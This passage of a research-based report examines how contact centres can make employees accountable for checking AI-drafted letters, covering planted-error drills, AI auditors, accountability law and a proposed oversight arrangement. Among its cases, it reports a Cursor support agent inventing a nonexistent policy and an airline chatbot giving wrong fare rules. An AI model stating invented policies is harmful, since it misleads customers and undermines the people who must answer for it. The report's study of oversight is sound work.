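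With either kind of extra display, students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They also took longer to decide that a display contained no T, averaging about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

In later experiments, students had to look for two different letters, and planted targets helped mainly with the letter that the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that students had learned to focus on shapes resembling that letter. If a company plants only wrong refund amounts, employees may get better at spotting those and still overlook a missing line about a power unit. The planted errors should copy mistakes that the tool has actually made, in roughly the same proportions.

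Planting errors only rarely may not produce the benefit seen in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues attribute that benefit mainly to people expecting more targets, and mixing in 50 extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting errors in 0.8% of drafts would raise the share with an error only from 1% to 1.8%. That increase may be enough to give employees a reason to check, but not enough to make them expect an error when they do.

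Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

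### Drills for AI drafts

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI advice. In a reliance drill, the organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI output and observes whether the user rejects it. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails that many companies send to test their staff. The mistake has to be one the user would have avoided working alone, or the drill tests the user's knowledge instead of their reliance on AI.

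The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. About 1 email in 1,000 would contain a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send it, the software would stop it from reaching the patient, and the doctor would hear about the mistake immediately. A doctor who kept missing mistakes might take a course. Widespread failures would be a reason to change the workflow, or even to remove the AI.

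Planting an error in 1 of every 1,000 drafts would be too rare to motivate the employee in the model. It would add only 0.048 minutes to the value of a check, and someone with 70 drafts a day would see a planted error about once every three weeks. A company can still use drills at this rate to find out whether its staff as a whole catch mistakes.

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results. One group would answer questions without AI, another would use AI, and a third would use AI and complete one or two drills. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drills might have made students reject good advice. A contact centre could run a similar trial by introducing planted errors in some teams before others.

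One objection to these drills is that they deceive employees. A company can reduce the deception by telling staff that some drafts contain planted errors, how it uses the results and who sees them. It can still keep the timing secret. It should not exaggerate how often the tool is wrong. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. In a contact centre, such exaggeration would be dishonest and would lead employees to reject more correct drafts.

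Drills can also damage trust. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked at any moment, grow too sceptical of AI or switch to AI tools that the company does not monitor. They recommend a conversation after each drill to explain its purpose. Mild consequences would also help, and they are enough in the model. The hour that an employee loses for missing an error could be spent going through the case with a colleague.

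The risk of a planted error reaching a customer is easier to control, at least for written drafts. If an employee approves the error, the software must stop the letter and restore the correct draft. If the employee corrects it, the letter can go out as usual. Live chats are harder because a customer is waiting, and employees should be able to suspend the drills during an emergency or a long queue.

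Drills also take time. Suppose a department of 40 employees handles 2,800 drafts a day, and 1% of them contain a genuine error. Suppose also that employees check drafts only when they have an incentive, and that they then check every draft and catch 80% of the genuine errors, or about 22 a day. The table is based on the assumption that each planted error takes 5 minutes to deal with and each case takes 2 minutes to audit.

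| | Errors in 0.8% of drafts, 25% audit | Errors in 1% of drafts, 5% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking by employees | 23.3 hours a day | 23.3 hours a day |
| Dealing with planted errors | 1.9 hours a day | 2.3 hours a day |
| Auditing | 23.3 hours a day | 4.7 hours a day |
| Total for each genuine error caught | About 130 minutes | About 81 minutes |

The planted errors take up very little of this time. Most of it goes into checking and auditing, so a company that thinks this takes too long should first decide which drafts need a check. Creating realistic errors takes extra work, although reviewers can collect them from past cases.

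### Can another AI tool do the auditing?

According to Singh, AI systems can now score every call and chat automatically and use sentiment analysis to estimate a customer's mood from their words. His company sells customer service, so his claim isn't independent evidence. These systems can also miss errors in the conversations they cover. A polite letter that wrongly refuses a repair could score well for tone, and an AI auditor that has only the letter can't check it against the technician's note.

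An AI auditor that can read the file could be much more efficient than random audits. In the department above, about 6 wrong letters a day remain after employees have checked the drafts. A random 25% audit would find 1 or 2 of them and take about 23 hours of review. Suppose an AI auditor flags 80% of wrong letters and 2% of correct ones. It would flag about 60 letters a day, including 4 or 5 wrong ones, and people could review them in two hours.

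However, only about 1 flag in 13 would be justified, so if each flag automatically lowered an employee's score, most penalties would be for correct letters. A person should therefore confirm the error before it affects the employee. Reviewers will also get used to false alarms and may start dismissing flags without reading the file.

Even an auditor this good does not fully restore the incentive to check. In the model, with an error rate of 1% and an 80% chance of tracing a missed error, a check is worth 0.384 minutes to the employee, less than the half-minute it takes. But the company would need to plant errors in only about 0.3% of drafts to make up the difference. An employee who trusts the auditor to catch everything may also check less, as people did when they believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system.

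The AI auditor is likely to miss some of the same things as the first tool, especially if both use the same model or the same incomplete summary. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations using the same AI systems can share their vulnerabilities, and the same concern applies to two tools within one company. If the first tool treats a vague remark about a power unit as unimportant, an auditor built on the same model may do so too. Their agreement would then make the refusal look more reliable than it is.

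A second AI tool that checks the first may repeat its mistakes. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model, giving it the original file, and having it list the evidence against the decision before it sees the draft. The two tools may still make the same mistakes, because developers often train models on similar text. When Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the incident reports, they counted a case only if three language models agreed, and one of the researchers still validated the ratings.

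Planted errors can test an AI auditor, but only for mistakes somebody already knows about. To find the others, people have to read a random sample of the letters the auditor passed, reading the file before each letter. Reading 5% of these letters for 60 working days would turn up about 3 errors if the auditor catches 80% of wrong letters, and about 13 if it catches only 20%. That difference is enough to distinguish a useful auditor from one that mostly repeats the first tool's mistakes.

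## What can an employee fairly answer for, and what must the company answer for?

An employee can fairly answer for checking a letter if they could open the customer's file, understood it, had time to read it and could stop the letter without getting into trouble. The company must answer for whether those conditions exist. It must also answer to the customer for a wrong letter, whoever approved it. Managers may find this division hard to apply, because people looking back at a failure tend to overestimate what the person closest to it could have done.

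### Matching accountability to control

*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) argues that accountability for AI should go to the people who have control. Control enables people to achieve good outcomes and avoid bad ones, the paper reasons, and accountability motivates them to use that control for the organisation's purposes instead of only their own. Bad outcomes become more likely if either control or accountability is missing. For example, someone who is accountable but has no control may want to prevent a wrong refusal and be unable to, while someone who has control but is not accountable has less reason to try.

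Both problems can arise at once when a person with control passes the accountability to someone without it. In the earlier example of a busy shift, 84 cases left no time for checking. A head of department would create both problems by setting that caseload and then asking employees to justify their checks.

Grote and colleagues define control as influence over a situation and enough understanding to see what is happening and predict what will follow. They divide AI systems by how much the systems adapt on their own. If a simple system is explainable and leaves the final decision to its users, the users answer for the outcomes. If developers have trained a system with many parameters and then frozen it, users have partial control at best, and the developers answer for the outcomes. Users have no control over a system that keeps learning, and if its developers cannot control how it works either,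 their senior management has to answer for that.

The employee bears some responsibility for the wrong television letter because they can compare it with the diagnostic report, even if they can't explain why the tool blamed the customer's home power supply. Classifying the tool as a whole would miss this, since a typical language model that drafts refusal letters seems to belong in the middle group, which would make its developer answerable. It is therefore better to apply the argument to each task than to each tool. The same employee may have real control over a letter whose evidence is in the file, but almost none over a fraud score that comes without reasons.

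Grote and colleagues present a theory without new data and leave it for others to test. They found few earlier studies of people who were accountable for things outside their control. In one of these, accountability caused less stress when people had more say over their own work.

Accountability can push people to gain control they don't yet have, but only if they have the power to change something. Grote and colleagues accept that developers may respond to accountability by limiting what an unpredictable system can do, for example by letting a face recognition system judge only well-lit photos. A head of claims who has to answer for unread diagnostic reports can lower the caseload, but an employee can only ask for a lower one.

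### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when people are held accountable for things they have little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system at that person's expense.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

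Elish argues that an account focused on the operators leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. An inquiry into the television letter could make the same omission. The log would show who pressed "approve", but not who decided that the diagnostic report should open in a separate program, or who thought 80 cases a shift was reasonable.

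Elish analyses a few well-known accidents, so her article does not show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Customer service also differs from running a nuclear plant because an employee can usually hold a letter while they find out more.

### What makes an approver's control real?

This difference supports the reply to Elish that the final approver does have some control, because no letter goes out until they approve it. But approving a letter is only part of control.

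Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have a way to prevent harm, know enough to choose it, be able to decide on it and carry it out, and want to prevent harm. They argue that the first three are enough to make someone morally responsible. They also warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

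For an employee who approves AI drafts, these conditions come down to four practical requirements:

- **The source record.** The employee can open the diagnostic report itself, because the AI tool's summary of it may omit the very line that matters.
- **Competence.** They know that a defect in the set's own power unit would fall under the warranty.
- **Time.** The caseload leaves enough minutes to read the report.
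- **Authority.** They can reject the draft without a penalty, and the rejection changes what the customer receives.

Companies can easily weaken the last of these by accident. If an employee can refuse a repair alone but needs a supervisor's signature to grant one, agreeing with the AI tool's refusal is much easier than overruling it. If "reject" sends the case back to the same tool, which then drafts the same letter, rejecting is not a real option. Grote and colleagues also recommend giving people time to add their own information and making sure that nobody suffers for overriding the AI.

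This table applies the argument to several ways the wrong television letter might have gone out. Its answers are judgements based on who had control, and a company's contracts may divide the work differently.

| What went wrong | Who can fairly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The employee had time to read the report but did not open it | The employee |
| The report was in a system that the employee could not open | Whoever decides on access |
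| The employee read the technician's note but had no training in what it meant | Whoever is in charge of training |
| The caseload left no time to read reports | Whoever set the caseload |
| The employee approved the letter because rejections lowered their score | Whoever designed the score |
| The tool often ignored technicians' notes, and staff had already reported this | Whoever manages the tool, and its supplier |

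Employees often have only partial control. An employee who has time to check only 35 of 70 drafts cannot fairly answer for all 70, but they can explain how they chose the 35. The company can fairly criticise them for checking $5 vouchers and leaving the refusals unread, but only if it had told them which cases mattered most.

A company can also expect employees to report when they can't check the AI tool's output properly. This is fair only if reporting is safe and a manager responds. If a manager ignores three reports about the same fault, that manager is more accountable for it than the employee.

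### Does control make employees feel responsible?

Control may also affect whether employees see the result as theirs. Blaurock, Büttgen and Schepers (2024), in *Designing Collaborative Intelligence Systems for Employee-AI Service Co-Production*, tested this with people who might use such tools at work. They distinguished process control, which lets employees influence what data and rules the AI uses, from outcome control, which lets them change or appeal its result. An employee who can correct the television letter has outcome control. If they can also tell the tool to consider the technician's note, they have process control too.

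In the first experiment, 309 employees of a European bank read about an AI system that would help them with a typical task. In one version, the system gave them both kinds of control, explained its results, asked for their opinion and let people and software each do what they were good at. In the other version, all of these features were weak. The stronger version raised employees' sense of responsibility for the outcome by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Because all the features changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which ones mattered.

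The second experiment varied each feature separately. In it, 345 human resources professionals imagined choosing the top five candidates for a job with an AI system's help, and each rated four versions of the system. On an 11-point scale, process control raised felt responsibility by 0.72 points, outcome control by 0.52, and explaining the results by 0.51. Asking for users' opinions made no clear difference (0.09). A pop-up reading "Are you happy with this draft?" may therefore do little to make employees feel responsible if they cannot change what the tool considers.

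Control also made these professionals more willing to follow the AI's advice, by 0.34 points for process control and 0.27 for outcome control. That is useful when the advice is good, but employees who feel in charge might also approve wrong advice with more confidence. Blaurock and colleagues described the systems to participants but did not ask them to judge actual candidates, so they could not measure whether anyone would have caught an error.

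The effects also depended on experience. Among 42 participants who already used AI for recruiting, neither kind of control measurably changed how responsible they felt. Among 42 similar participants who did not use it, process control raised the rating by 1.61 points and outcome control by 1.31. With every feature weak, the experienced users' estimated rating was already 7.8, compared with 4.1 for the others. They may have learned that people will attribute the result to them however the software works. Employees who approve drafts every day are more like the experienced group, so a company should give them control mainly so they can correct mistakes, and should not expect it to make them feel much more responsible.

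Felt responsibility also differs from the felt accountability discussed earlier, since nobody in these scenarios was going to ask for an explanation. But both kinds of control also reduced participants' concern that working with AI would make their work less meaningful.

### When the software leaves one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software takes choices away. They had 274 participants watch ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on their group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out the unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everybody experienced a failure.

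Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no measurable difference. The group with one action made the best decisions in the first nine videos because the AI always left the correct action available.

These participants could also refuse the remaining action, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing was a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing would not have saved the drone. An employee who can only approve a letter or leave the customer without an answer is in a similar position. A second useful option, such as sending a question to the technician, might restore much of their sense of responsibility. The option would have to work, and Faas and colleagues warn that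 designers may be tempted to add choices just for show.

It was reasonable for the participants to feel less responsible, because they did have less influence. This would become a problem if their employer still treated them as the person who decides. The results come from ratings by people who had probably never supervised a drone. It is also unclear whether participants blamed the AI more instead, because the article's summary reports no change in how responsible they thought the AI was, while its detailed results report a difference between having one action and having six.

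### How outsiders judge the person in the middle

Managers who review a failure did not experience the pressure or see exactly what the employee saw. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, compared such judgements with a calculation of how much a worker could contribute. They measure the human share of a decision as follows:

human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

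X is the action the person takes and Y is the signal from the automated system. H(X) measures how uncertain the action is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains once we know the signal. The share is 0 if the person always does what the system indicates, and 1 if their actions have nothing to do with the signal.

The researchers applied this to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts cleaning it. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a full container is empty, and the cleaning fluid ruins the milk. But 99.975% of the alerts for a container are correct, while operators estimated that their own impression of whether it is empty is right about 90% of the time.

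Cleaning a full container costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and walking over to inspect an empty one costs 750 in lost production. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the chance that they are right is only about 0.2%, so following the alert costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for an inspection. The best policy is therefore always to follow the alert, which makes the operator's share of the decision zero.

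People at the factory disagreed about how responsible an operator was in a case that Douer and colleagues described to them, in which the operator followed a false alert and about 2,000 litres of milk had to be thrown away. A control-room operator thought the person had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers report that people in their earlier laboratory experiments also tended to assign more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation.

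Only one person in each job rated the case, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement of what managers think. The supervisor's objection also matters, because whether someone "could have done nothing" depends on which actions we consider. The calculation includes a 15-minute inspection, but the operator could also have called the supervisor in the scenario, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. On the same figures, a call that cost less than 11 shekels would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts.

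A contact centre could calculate the same share from its logs. If an AI tool recommends refusing half of all claims and approving the rest, and an employee reverses 10% of each kind of recommendation, the employee's share is about 47%. If they reverse 1%, it is about 8%. But an employee who reads every file and agrees with the tool would have the same low share as one who reads none. The share measures how much influence an employee had, but whether it is fair to hold them accountable depends on how much they could have had. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model*, which introduced this measure, also distinguishes the duties a person is accountable for from their influence on outcomes.

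Research on cars is another reason to be cautious about blame. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held occupants of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than they held taxi passengers, although neither had any control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people also blame drivers for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid.

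Not all studies find a bias against humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) reports three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. Managers may therefore blame an approver because they assume that a careful employee would have noticed the error. A company can test that assumption by giving a few other employees the same file and draft, the usual time, and no hint that something went wrong. If most of them approve the draft too, the fault probably lies in how the company organised the work.

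### What the company owes the customer

Customers don't need to know how a company divides accountability among its staff. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

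Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this would in effect make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

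The decision does not bind other courts, and the legal grounds would differ elsewhere. But a company would find it hard to escape the court's reasoning by adding a human approver, because employers generally answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline would hardly have done better if an employee had approved the same message. The retailer in the television case is in a weaker position, because if the warranty covers the defect, it owes the repair regardless of what is in the letter.

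Some companies answer for their AI tool's statements without a court ordering them to. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor complained that it logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told one of them by email that this was a new policy, although no such policy existed. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A co-founder apologised publicly, and the company began to label support emails written by AI. The company's response set no legal rule, but the cancellations show that an invented policy can cost a company more than one customer's refund.

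### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The article specifically mentions automation bias, so providers must also consider that people may rely too much on the output.

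Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious problems to the provider. These requirements resemble the conditions for real control, except that the article does not mention time. But a company could hardly claim to give "necessary support" if its caseload left no time for the checks.

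The Act places these duties on providers and the organisations that use the systems. It does not make an employee personally liable for failing to notice an error. Faas and colleagues, citing Sterz and colleagues, argue that oversight that gives people only pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives companies more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

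Many customer service tools will remain outside these duties even then. The annex covers areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services. A tool that drafts replies about late parcels or television warranties normally falls outside all of these areas. But the annex usually covers a bank's tool for assessing whether a customer can repay a loan, and an insurer's tool for pricing life or health cover. A company has to look at what each tool is used to decide, because two tools in the same contact centre can fall into different categories.

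The annex also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The high-risk duties may therefore apply to the AI auditor that scores a contact centre's employees but not to the centre's drafting tool. Employers must inform affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act also generally bans software that infers employees' emotions from their voices or faces, which is a problem for some products that score the mood of calls.

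### When does a person's approval count?

Data-protection law can apply even when the AI Act's oversight duties don't. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a customer who has consented can still ask for a person to step in and can contest the decision.

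Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The automated decision can therefore happen before any employee sees the case. British law now uses a similar test, based on whether there was meaningful human involvement.

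A dispute over one television may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but the refusal of a loan usually would be. Where the rule applies, the company will struggle to show that a person considered the file if its logs show employees approving 99.9% of refusals after an average of four seconds. The company would also contradict itself if it told the regulator that its employees make the decisions but gave them no time to do so.

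### Individual accountability in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds individuals to account at several levels of a company. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must record which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, the FCA can take action against the manager responsible, but it must show that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

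Most other employees in these firms must follow conduct rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence. An employee breaches them only if personally at fault, which means acting deliberately or falling below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances. For someone who approves AI drafts, those circumstances would presumably include their caseload, their training and whether the right document was in the file.

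The FCA said in 2024 that its existing rules, including this regime, already apply to firms' use of AI. Under those rules, an employee in a bank's contact centre who ignored a customer's file might have to explain why. If nobody had time to read the files, the FCA could ask the senior manager what they had done about it. A retailer that repairs televisions has no such regulator, but it can still write down in advance which manager answers for the caseload, the training and the tool.

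## What would a full arrangement for a contact centre look like?

A contact centre needs a different arrangement for each kind of work. Employees can check a routine reply in half a minute, need several minutes for a warranty claim, and never see most of what an AI agent does on its own. Published frameworks mostly help a company decide who is in charge of AI and offer little guidance on what an employee has to do with an AI draft. A company must therefore work out much of the arrangement itself and test it.

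### What published frameworks ask for

*RAISE* (Alkire, Bilgihan and colleagues, 2024) proposes principles for using AI responsibly in service companies. Accountability is one of its five ethical foundations, along with privacy, transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. It means identifying whom the use of data affects and making someone responsible for the effects. The paper calls for service organisations, policymakers, AI developers, researchers and customers to work together, but does not list employees as a separate group. Its principles do not specify who should read the warranty letter.

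van Riel, Tabatabaei and colleagues, in *A new competitive edge*, pay more attention to employees. They write about service climate, which is how employees perceive the company's policies and what it rewards. They advise leaders to define what people and AI are each responsible for, and personnel departments to measure how accurately employees use what the AI tells them. They also recommend evaluating teams as a whole. That could weaken checking, since people in Cymek's experiments checked less when only the team's result counted, so a company that rewards teams should still give each person individual feedback.

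Two widely used general frameworks are similarly broad. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, calls for documented roles, trained staff, defined human oversight and executives who take responsibility for AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, has similar requirements and adds a way for staff to report concerns. Auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. Neither document specifies how long an employee should have for a check or what they should be able to explain afterwards.

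Singapore's framework for AI agents is more specific. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as finding an order and paying a refund. The government launched the framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

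Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes four levels of human involvement with AI agents. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or watch without approving anything. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check whether the oversight still works. It also accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything when a company uses agents on a large scale.

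A company should divide responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. IMDA recommends training the people who use an AI agent and telling them clearly what it can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

IMDA also suggests monitoring how often people override the AI and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose 3% of the AI's drafts contain an error. An employee who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct drafts overrides the AI about 4.3% of the time. An employee who catches only 20% of the errors but rejects 3.8% of the correct drafts has about the same override rate. To tell the two employees apart, the company needs to know which drafts were wrong.

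### What companies say they do

Industry figures suggest that many companies have not decided who is accountable for AI. In *AI Accountability Is Broken*, Stone (2026) reports that only 31% of customer experience managers surveyed by the company OpCo said they had a comprehensive, company-wide policy on AI governance and accountability. When asked who "owns" AI accountability, 22% named existing department heads, 20% said nobody formally had the job, and 20% said every employee was accountable for "AI transformation" in their own role.

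The last answer is ambiguous, because an employee could be held accountable for adopting AI tools without having to explain how they checked a draft. Stone writes for a trade site and does not say how many people responded or how OpCo chose them, so these figures are weaker evidence than an independent survey would be.

Companies' published principles are also poor evidence of what their employees do. Le and Kunz offer managers the example of Deloitte, a consulting firm whose framework for trustworthy AI emphasises employees' accountability. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a government report that cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after publication, and the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative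 AI tool. The framework evidently did not ensure that somebody checked that the references existed, though one case does not show that it is useless.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 contact-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, said it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and let the employees stay. The mistake was in the bank's planning, so no employee could have caught it by checking a draft. A company that cuts staff before measuring the work that remains may also leave employees no time for checking.

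### What customers do when a person has the final say

A field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks gives better evidence about real customers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) first asked 27 bankers to assess past personal loans as possible investments. For each loan, the banker rated the risk and recommended whether to invest. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and could revise both answers. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid the banker ten euros for each one that was right.

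The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The bankers didn't improve the AI's advice, though they didn't clearly make it worse.

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest in ten of these loans. They had 100 euros for each loan, and some of them received real payouts. They decided once alone and once after receiving advice. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

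Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from the banker with the AI than from the AI alone. The advice differed on six of the ten loans, and Yang and colleagues adjusted for this. On the four loans where it was identical, customers followed the banker with the AI in 79% of decisions and the AI alone in 68%. Customers relied on the banker about as much when they did not know that an AI had helped.

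A follow-up experiment with 87 online participants suggests that customers did not expect better advice from a banker. These participants thought bankers alone were right less than 70% of the time, and they were later told that their own adviser was right 70% of the time. They still followed the banker with the AI about 7 points more often. Emotional trust seemed to explain part of the difference among participants who were unsure of their own decisions.

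Customers at the bank benefited from following the advice. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher in the group with a banker and an AI. That estimate uses logarithms, which give heavy losses a lot of weight, so it does not mean that the average customer took home 45% more money. Yang and colleagues also warn that the same trust would hurt customers if the advice were bad.

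Although people probably resist a refusal more than they resist investment advice, a customer may still be less likely to question the refusal in the wrong television letter if a named employee has signed it. Adding a human approver could then reduce complaints without reducing errors, so a company should not put an employee's name on a letter that nobody has read. The experiment cannot show whether accountability made the bankers more careful, because all of them had the same reward for accuracy.

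### An arrangement for three kinds of work

A contact centre for an electronics retailer might have three groups of employees. The first approves routine replies about deliveries and opening hours, the second decides refunds and warranty claims with the help of AI drafts, and the third supervises AI agents that handle simple chats alone.

The table sets out an arrangement for each group. "Experiments" means researchers have tested something close to the choice with AI output. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from other tasks, such as searching images or monitoring machines. "Judgement" means the choice follows from an argument that nobody has tested directly.

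| | Routine replies | Refunds and warranties | AI agents acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The employee who approves the reply (analogy) | One named owner for each case (analogy) | The supervisor for what reaches them, and the agent's manager for everything else (judgement) |
| To whom? | A colleague from a rotating group of reviewers (analogy) | An experienced claims colleague who reads the file first (analogy) | A supervisor of other agents (judgement) |
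| For what? | How they compared names, dates and amounts with the customer's record (experiments) | What evidence in the file supported the decision (judgement) | Their approvals, their responses to alerts and the finished chats they reviewed (judgement) |
| When? | Later the same day, with notice before the shift (analogy) | In writing before the AI draft appears, and sometimes again before the letter goes out (experiments) | Before a large or irreversible action, and the same day for finished chats (judgement) |
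| Time allowed | Half a minute (judgement) | Four minutes (judgement) | Five minutes for an approval and four for a finished chat (judgement) |
| Authority to override | Edit or reject the draft without a penalty (judgement) | Grant, refuse or ask the technician, with no extra signature for disagreeing with the AI (judgement) | Take over a chat, reverse an action, or pause that type of action for all customers (judgement) |
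| Form of audit | Planted errors in 1% of drafts and a random audit of 5% (analogy) | A random audit of 4%, and a second independent decision on large refusals (analogy) | A random review of 10% of finished chats, some with planted errors (analogy) |

Only two of the 21 choices are based on experiments with AI output, and those experiments have the weaknesses described earlier. Eleven are based on judgement. A company should therefore treat the table as a first version to test.

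The arrangement also has to fit into a shift. This table assumes 420 working minutes, and the centre would need to replace the figures with its own measurements.

| | Routine replies | Refunds and warranties | AI agents acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for each employee | 70 | 40 | 400 chats, most of which they never see |
| Checking | 35 minutes | 168 minutes, including two second decisions | 310 minutes for 30 approvals and 40 finished chats |
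| Other work | 350 minutes | 240 minutes | 100 minutes for taking over 10 chats |
| Left for reviews and questions | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |

**Routine replies.** An employee can check a draft in half a minute only if the software shows the relevant line of the customer's record beside it. The rates for planted errors and audits come from the earlier checking model, assuming that 1% of drafts contain an error. Employees don't have time to justify each reply in writing, so the reviewer asks them about a few later in the day, including some they rewrote.

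**Refunds and warranties.** The arrangement relies on a written reason for these cases. As in the example of the missing charger, the employee notes the evidence before seeing the AI draft. For the television, the note might be, "The technician suspects the set's own power unit." The arrangement doesn't rely on planted errors here because each check takes four minutes. In the same model, the company would have to plant errors in about 8% of drafts, or more than three a day for each employee, to give employees enough reason to do the check.

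The savings bank used a similar order, with bankers assessing each loan before they saw the AI's rating. They needed about ten minutes for ten loans, but each loan came with only seven facts, and a warranty file can be much longer. Employees could also start writing the same vague sentence for every claim, so the reviewer has to compare each sentence with its claim file.

**AI agents acting alone.** The AI agents may answer questions and pay refunds of up to $50. A supervisor must approve larger refunds, and the AI agents must never refuse a warranty claim. In IMDA's terms, people approve the critical steps and only observe the rest.

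The manager who sets the agents' permissions answers for the chats that no supervisor saw, and for whether the company reviews enough of them. With 20 supervisors, the agents would handle about 8,000 chats a day and people would review 800 at random. If a fault affects a share q of all chats, the chance that a sample of n chats includes at least one case is:

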